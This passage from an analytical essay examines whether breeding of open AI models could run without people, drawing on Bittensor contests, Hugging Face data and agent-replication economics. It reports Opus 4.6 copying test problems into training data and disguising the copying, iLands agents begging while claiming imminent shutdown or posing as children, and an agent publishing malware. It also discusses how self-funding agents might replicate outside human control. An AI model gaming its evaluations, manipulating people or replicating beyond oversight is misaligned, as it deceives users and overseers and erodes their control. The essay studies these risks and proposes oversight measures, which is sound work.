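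Other miners also used winners as parents. In *R959*, ledgernova names the 36th winner as the parent of a model trained on preferred and rejected answers. *sn120-ring-r34-3085* is instead a merge that adds 85% of the king's task vector and 30% of another donor's to a base model. In its maker's own test, it beat the king by 0.0024, just above the required 0.002.

| Competition | What the score rewards | Lead a challenger needs | Winners as parents |
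|---|---|---|---|
| Subnet 9 (2024) | Predicting web text | 0.5% | Yes, by design |
| Subnet 97 (March 2026) | Imitating a larger model | 1% | Not mentioned in the rules |
| Subnet 3 (June–August 2026) | Predicting a changing mix of text | 0.0015, with high confidence | Yes, by design |
| Subnet 120 (8 August 2026) | Reasoning that helps a teacher model | 0.02 and three standard errors | Yes, in several documented entries |

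Affine had named four winners by 8 August and was on its 41st by 25 August, according to *AFF_results*. Rule changes may explain part of the increase. The required lead fell from 0.02 to 0.002, but the organisers also redefined the score, so the two thresholds are not directly comparable.

### Who sets the rules and who pays

Nobody approves each winner in these competitions, but people have repeatedly changed the rules that decide who wins. Affine's first two winners got their titles retroactively, after the organisers relaxed a limit. Subnet 9 switched to a different text collection because its operators decided the old one was limiting miners' progress. Since people set the rules, these competitions are still artificial selection, even though the owners may never look at the models.

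An owner can also decide that the winner of one competition will be the parent in another. Miners on Subnet 37 first had to turn Subnet 9's best model into a chatbot, according to Macrocosmos' *Subnet 37 Incentive Mechanism*. The multiple-choice questions in Subnet 37's test later came from a third subnet, which generated them from Wikipedia. So software wrote some of the test, but Macrocosmos' *Subnet 37 Competitions* shows that the company chose the source of the questions and the other tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically. The roadmap in *Bittensor Subnet 47* likewise includes a future competition that starts from a Teutonic model.

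An AI agent may have taken over some of the rule-setting on one subnet. TAO Daily's *The Subnet That Runs Itself* claims that an agent called Arbos runs Subnet 97, patching exploits and adjusting incentives. If so, the agent partly decides which models win. But the article is promotional, and a log of rule changes that the agent made without instructions would be much better evidence. Even then, Arbos would only be managing the breeding of other models, unless the competition also bred the model that Arbos runs on.

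Bittensor pays by formula, but the money ultimately comes from people who buy its tokens. BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* reports that the network halved its output of new tokens to 3,600 TAO a day in December 2025, and that subnets receive new tokens only if more capital flows into them than out. Investors therefore help decide which competitions survive, but they don't choose the winning models, and some may let programs trade for them.

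Paying customers could replace some of this money. TAO Daily's *AFFINE (Subnet 120)* describes a plan in which another subnet, Chutes, serves Affine's winning models to users, and the revenue funds further development. Revenue would affect the size of the prize but not who gets it, because an Affine model becomes the next parent by winning a duel, regardless of how much it earns.

In *Gradients* (Subia-Waud, 2025), miners compete over fine-tuning jobs rather than to beat one reigning model. Subia-Waud compared their results with those of commercial services on 180 jobs and reports that the miners beat one service, TogetherAI, in every comparison. A tournament tries many settings for each job, so this is good evidence that making more attempts helps, but weaker evidence that competition itself does.

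Bittensor was still active in autumn 2026, though its focus had moved towards selling services. BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026) reports that more than 70 subnet teams attended a conference in Montreal at the end of September. The IOTA team presented plans to let outside developers train models on its network. Another proposal, Gamma, would let subnets spend part of their token income directly on computing, automating one more payment that people now arrange.

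Control over the competitions is more concentrated than the number of subnets suggests. Steeves has had a leading role in the network and in two of its main model-breeding contests. BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Bittensor Commons Announces Exploit Summit* (2026) lists him as Affine's chief executive, and he is the first author of Teutonic's technical report.

### Routers and agents that choose models

Software can also affect which models spread by deciding which ones get used. A router is a program that passes each request to one of several models, such as a cheap model for easy questions and a stronger one for hard questions. Routing directs money to models but doesn't create derivatives of them. A model that gets more requests will have more derivatives only if its owner spends the income on making them or other developers notice its popularity and build on it.

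Some routers choose between companies that host the same model, so their traffic is a poor measure of which models software selects. BTC-ECHO cites a report by the asset manager Grayscale that ranks Chutes as the leading host on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosting companies. Because the ranking compares suppliers of computing, it doesn't show whose models the software selected.

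An agent that trains models has a more direct influence, because it may pick the parent model. The Affine toolkit follows a fixed rule, so its choice reveals no preference. But a general-purpose agent told to fine-tune "a good small model" might favour one whose name was common in its training data, or one with clear instructions, and that model's family could then grow even if it were no better than others. Researchers could measure this by giving agents the same job many times, shuffling the names and descriptions of the available models, and counting which ones the agents picked.

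TAO Daily's *Synth City Sets the Blueprint for Agentic Mining on Bittensor* describes agents that plan experiments, train models, fix errors and publish the winners for Subnet 50. People can also run the system by hand, so a published model doesn't by itself show that an agent made the decisions.

### Agents meant to earn their keep

An agent that paid for its own computing would remove another human decision. Software already makes financial transactions with no person involved (Wu, 2026, *Where AI meets blockchain*), but earning money is much harder than spending it.

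TAO Daily's *How to Build Self-Running AI Agents on Bittensor* is a guide to agents that trade to cover their costs. It suggests a budget of $20 to $200 a month and says that many people start with $500 to $1,000 of trading capital, while Steeves used $10,000. At $100 a month, an agent with $1,000 would have to make 10% a month to break even, and one with $10,000 would need 1%. The guide warns that trading agents lose money, especially while their owners are adjusting them. It is evidence that people are attempting this, but not that any agent has supported itself, since a person also supplies the starting capital. Documenting an agent's income would require accounts that show earnings after computing costs and exclude the owner's deposits.

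To reproduce, even a profitable agent would also have to start copies of itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested AI models on some of the capabilities this would take. The models' success rate in controlled tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but the institute judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

A 60% success rate on separate tasks can still mean a low success rate for the whole job. If copying took four independent steps and a model completed each one 60% of the time, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. Real systems would add obstacles such as identity checks and staff who notice unexpected bills. An agent built on an open-weight model can download its own weights rather than steal them, but it would still need a computer to run them on and a way to keep paying for it.

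## What would have to hold for selection to run without people

Selection among open models would run without people if software did five things in the same population. It would have to make new variants that inherit from their parents, judge them by criteria that no person set, publish them, choose parents from among them, and pay for the next round with money earlier models had earned. Software has done some of these things in separate projects, but no documented loop does all five.

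Natural selection doesn't need all of these conditions. In Tierra, programs competed without anyone choosing the winners, even though a person had bought the computer and switched it on. But whoever pays for a selection loop can stop it or change its rules, so a population is outside people's control only if it also covers its own costs.

### How far the evidence goes

| Condition | Verdict | What would change the verdict |
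|---|---|---|
| Software makes heritable variants | Met | Automated lines stop improving unless people supply new base models |
| No person sets the criterion | Not met | A loop in which the models being bred write the tests, or in which income alone decides what gets copied |
| Software publishes the models | Met | The Hub requires a person to approve each upload |
| Software picks the parents | Met in part | Records of many generations in which no person picked a parent or wrote the rule for picking one |
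| Earlier models pay for the next round | Not met | Accounts showing that profits paid for offspring, with the owner's deposits left out |

AutoMerger and the agents in PostTrainBench produced variants without anyone approving them, and a fine-tuned model inherits nearly all of its parent's weights. It is less certain that useful traits last for many generations. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that related models on the Hub have more similar metadata, such as licences, languages and task labels, than random pairs do, but it did not compare their behaviour. Two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which suggests that developers keep making the same changes.

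Selection without people would need a criterion that no person set, which is the hardest condition to meet through testing. In AC/DC a language model wrote the tasks, but that model never changed, and people designed the filters. Bittensor's contests ran for weeks without anyone approving the winners, but their organisers kept rewriting the rules. Income could replace tests altogether if models had to pay for their own copies.

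Publication is easy by comparison. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an agent published malware disguised as models on Hugging Face, which disabled all 13 repositories the same day. Software can therefore put models online without permission, but it can't keep them there if the platform's owner objects.

Software has also chosen which models to use as parents. AutoMerger picked YamShadow from a leaderboard, and one Affine toolkit always trains from the reigning model. But a person wrote the rule that each program followed, and a person may have entered YamShadow on the leaderboard, so the condition that software choose the parents is only partly met.

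The payment condition is the furthest from being met. Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* describes Automaton, an agent that can use its profits to fund a copy of itself, according to the project's description. That is a design rather than a result, and copying an agent doesn't by itself produce a newly trained model. On a platform called iLands, agents stop when their computing credit runs out. newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία* reports that one of the platform's roughly 80,000 agents received $20 for a job and $50 for describing what it is like to be an AI agent, after a philosopher posted its email online. Few of the other agents can expect similar publicity.

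Even the leading AI companies rely largely on outside investors, not customers, to finance their spending, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

### How much a model would have to earn

Suppose a model earns m dollars a month after running costs, keeps this up for T months and spends all of it on training offspring. If each attempt costs c dollars, the model can pay for mT/c attempts. If a fraction q of them produce a model that earns as well as its parent, and the rest earn nothing, the number of successors it leaves is

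R = mTq / c

A value above 1 means that the population can grow. Below 1, it shrinks unless somebody adds money.

PostTrainBench gives a rough figure for c. One job cost up to $30 in processor rental and, with Opus 4.6, up to about $27 in fees, so c is up to about $57. If c is $57 and, to use two invented numbers, a model earns for six months and one attempt in twenty succeeds, then R = m × 6 × 0.05 / 57, which is above 1 only if the model earns more than $190 a month.

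The answer depends heavily on the invented numbers:

| Months of earning (T) | Needed if 1% of attempts succeed | If 5% succeed | If 20% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1,900 a month | $380 | $95 |
| 6 | $950 | $190 | $48 |
| 12 | $475 | $95 | $24 |

The available evidence on how often attempts succeed does not cover earnings. Agents using AutoTrainess kept 7 of 111 trained models, or 6%, and 4 of the first 271 entries in the Affine contest won, or 1.5%. Both required beating an existing model, which should be harder than matching it, so q could be higher than these figures. It could also be lower, because a model that does as well as its parent on a test may still attract no customers.

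The cost is uncertain too. Rank and colleagues list fees of $600 to $750 for Opus 4.6, which probably cover all 28 jobs. If they covered only one, c would be at least $630 and the model would need to earn $2,100 a month. With the cheapest agents, c would be about $31, most of it for the processor, and the model would need to earn about $105 a month.

The $190 a month is profit, so a model would also have to cover its running costs. Renting an H100 around the clock at $2.50 to $3 an hour costs $1,800 to $2,160 a month, so a model that needed a whole one would have to sell about $2,000 to $2,350 worth of work each month. A small model could run on much cheaper hardware, but its competitors could too.

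The model's own offspring would be among those competitors. Suppose customers will pay one family of translation models a total of $19,000 a month beyond its running costs. The family can't grow past 100 models, because at that size each member earns only $190 a month. For the family to keep growing, some descendants would have to find different work, which makes q smaller.

A family can also die out while R is above 1. A model that earns $228 a month can pay for 24 attempts in six months and leaves 1.2 successors on average. If the attempts are independent, all 24 will fail 29% of the time, and the family has about a two in three chance of eventually dying out. Somebody who started many such families would probably see most disappear and a few grow.

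### Growth is not selection

R above 1 permits growth, but it doesn't show that selection is taking place. If every model leaves an average of 1.2 successors whatever its traits, the population will be about six times larger after ten generations, but its mix of traits will be the same apart from chance changes. In the Price equation, this corresponds to zero covariance between the trait and the number of successors.

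Selection requires R to differ between models because of a trait they pass on. Suppose polite translation models leave 1.3 successors each and blunt ones leave 1.1. If the population starts evenly divided, the polite models will make up 84% of it after ten generations.

Selection can also happen in a shrinking population. If polite models leave an average of 0.9 successors each and blunt ones 0.6, 100 of each become about 59 and 8 after five generations. The polite share rises from 50% to 88% even as the whole population heads towards extinction. An observer can therefore use R to judge whether a population can last without subsidies, and compare R between variants to see which ones selection favours.

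### Why this is not the question of an intelligence explosion

Cunningham and colleagues study a different feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that makes AI better. They ask when this would produce what they call self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stay fixed. In their simplest calibration, this happens if

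(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing it takes to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes the return 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate the effect of better algorithms on the index at about 6.5, which means that a threefold gain in efficiency adds about 7 points.

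The effect of capability on research effort must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, which works out to 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9% per point. The researchers think the engineers probably overestimated their gain, which would make the loop weaker still. But they also think the effect has been growing, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold than the 9% average suggests. Two of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't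 rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Either threshold could be reached without the other. A laboratory could achieve self-sustaining acceleration while its staff still approved every model, and a population of translation models could multiply for years without getting any better at translation. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish what AI could do from what it is allowed to do. AI might become able to match human researchers at the same cost, but companies might still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption.

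The two questions are still connected, because better research agents would make offspring cheaper to produce and more likely to succeed. A model would then need less income, but this wouldn't determine who owns its bank account.

### Why people might leave the loop

Competition rewards those who remove slow human choices. In the Teutonic contest on Bittensor, a new model won about every eight hours, so a competitor who waited overnight to make each decision would often have found a different model to beat by morning. Software that picks the parent and starts training straight away has an advantage. Competitors can therefore end up removing human selectors just by trying to win, even if none of them set out to do so.

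*What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that agents that earn more than they spend can survive, survivors can replicate, and replicators will evolve. The essay describes its scenarios as illustrative parables, not predictions. The weakest step is from surviving to replicating, because an owner can keep the profit. An owner who takes 80% of it raises the income needed from $190 to $950 a month. But owners who reinvest everything will end up with more agents than owners who don't, so over time most agents might belong to people who let them multiply.

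Costs are also falling. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, the computing needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year. If the cost of an attempt fell as quickly, it would be $19 after one year, and a model would need to earn only $63 a month. But a rival could also make the same translator for $19 and charge less for its work, so m might fall along with c.

### Why people might stay in it

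The simplest objection is that people own everything such a population would need. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* documents a company that an AI agent runs with a budget of $100. A person had to set up its accounts, because an AI can't legally do so. The company had earned nothing by its second day, which is far too early to judge, but a similar AI-run business mentioned in its log still reported no revenue on its website after about 200 days.

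Ownership is less of a safeguard if the owner isn't paying attention. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the Hub removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many similar ones online. In July it hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safety filters. Nvidia, which has bought Hugging Face, could presumably delete any of them, but it would first have to notice them and decide to do so.

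Another objection is that new base models displace whole lineages. Labonne switched AutoMerger to Llama 3 soon after Meta released it, and the older crosses had no more automated offspring. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* shows that the ten largest families on the Hub grew quickly and then levelled off. Displacement would produce that pattern, but so would a family running out of interested developers. If a new base model ended a line's income after three months instead of six, the income needed would double to $380.

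An automated loop could move its training data and methods to the new base model. This would still count as inheritance by Hendrycks's loose standard, but most of the new model's traits would come from the company that trained the base. The loop might not always depend on such a company. Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gives a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

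Bad scoring could stall a loop before the other conditions matter. In one PostTrainBench run, Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and changed only the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. A loop that selects models by such scores will produce models that pass its test but serve its customers poorly.

Using income as the score would correct some of this, because disappointed customers leave. But selecting on income favors whatever brings in money. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes iLands agents that ask strangers for $20 and say they will be shut down without it, sometimes while pretending to be children. If that worked, and if the money paid for copies, the population would get better at begging. Selection can therefore continue even when poor scoring stops useful progress.

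Improvements also get harder to find. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors had already made the training many times faster, and METR very roughly estimates that each further percent cost them $2,500. The Decoder reports that the AI models made only small contributions. A breeding loop may likewise succeed often at first and then rarely. If the success rate fell from 5% to 1%, a model would need to earn $950 a month instead of $190.

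For now the objections seem stronger, mainly because no agent has been shown to cover its costs, let alone those of its offspring. The first loop to run nearly without people will probably be a profitable one that someone sets up, tells to reinvest and stops monitoring, rather than an escaped agent.

### What to measure on the Hub

Such a loop would be hard to recognise from outside, because its models would look like anyone else's uploads. Researchers could start by estimating what share of parents software chooses. Each month, they could draw 1,000 parent–child links at random and use session logs or ask the uploader to find out who or what picked the parent and who wrote the selection rule. If they got answers for all 1,000, they could estimate the share to within about 3 percentage points. Sampling links rather than models counts each parent once for every derivative, which is necessary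 for splitting the Price equation between people and software. However, people who run bots may be the least likely to answer.

The share of computing paid for with earlier models' earnings is harder to find out, because the Hub doesn't record who paid for a training run. Owners would have to disclose how much a model earned, how much of that went into training its offspring, and how much money they added themselves. Bittensor's rewards shouldn't count in full as earnings from customers, since much of their value comes from investors who buy the token.

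It would also be useful to know whether traits spread even when nobody scores for them. Researchers would need to pick the traits in advance, such as how often a model refuses requests, how long its answers are or how much it flatters the user, and then test parent and child models for them directly.

The spread of a trait among models isn't enough to show selection. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* examined 320,065 cases of a model inheriting from a parent. The licence changed in 15% of them, mostly from restrictive terms to looser ones, and sometimes apparently against the parent's own terms. Looser licences appear to be spreading even though no leaderboard scores them. But the licence changes when somebody uploads the child, so these changes don't show that models with loose licences have more derivatives, which is what selection would mean.

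The same study found the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically" in about 30% of derivatives' model cards. It appears in fine-tunes and adapters but not in merges, so it probably comes from fine-tuning software, and nobody selected for it either.

Convincing evidence of selection without people would be a trait that nobody scored, that makes models more likely to become parents, and that spreads mainly through parents that software picked. If the trait spread mainly through parents that people picked, this would be what Darwin called unconscious selection.

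### Provenance records and their costs

All these measurements depend on knowing which model came from which. Rana and Singh's proposal to require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records would help, but records that uploaders keep voluntarily tend to deteriorate. About a third of the models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* have no model card, and a child model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's.

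Researchers can instead try to infer ancestry from the models themselves. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) aims to rebuild family trees, but it assumes that each model has one parent and that no generation is missing. The first assumption fails for merged models, which have more than one parent, and the second would often fail for a breeding loop that publishes only its winners.

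*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) tests claimed ancestry by prompting the models, and its sample of Llama and Qwen derivatives includes merges. The test collects five answers to each of 50 prompts from six datasets, or 1,500 answers per model. Checking all 2.67 million models on the Hub this way would take about four billion answers, so the test makes more sense as a spot check on suspicious or widely used models.

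Neither method can show who chose the parent. That requires a log of the decision, but many companies would refuse to publish an agent's session log because it can contain private data, trade secrets or passwords. Hugging Face or an auditor could hold the logs privately, but then outsiders would have to trust whoever held them. The paperwork would also be harder for small developers than for large companies, and a dishonest operator could still write "chosen by a person" in every entry.

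### Limits on automated publishing

The Hub could also limit how many models a program may publish. The limit would have to be very low to matter, because AutoMerger uploaded fewer than eight models a day. A cap of five a day would have slowed it, but would also stop someone from using a script to upload a dozen compressed versions of one model in a day. People could get around any cap by opening more accounts, much as they got around the weekly limit on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

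Requiring a person to approve each upload would put someone back in the loop, at least formally. The Hub grew from about 1.86 million models in July 2025 to 2.67 million at the end of February 2026, or roughly 3,500 a day. If its staff spent five minutes on each, the work would take about 290 hours a day, or 36 eight-hour shifts. A large company could afford that, but five minutes is enough to read a model card, not to find out how the model behaves. If uploaders approved their own models, the review would cost Hugging Face almost nothing, but many would approve them without looking.

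A narrower rule would apply only to accounts that publish automatically and whose models become parents of further automated uploads. It would spare most hobbyists and let reviewers focus on possible breeding loops. But it would depend on the same provenance records, which operators can leave out or falsify. It would also miss loops that keep their models on rented servers without publishing them, where only the company that owns the servers and the customer renting them could notice.
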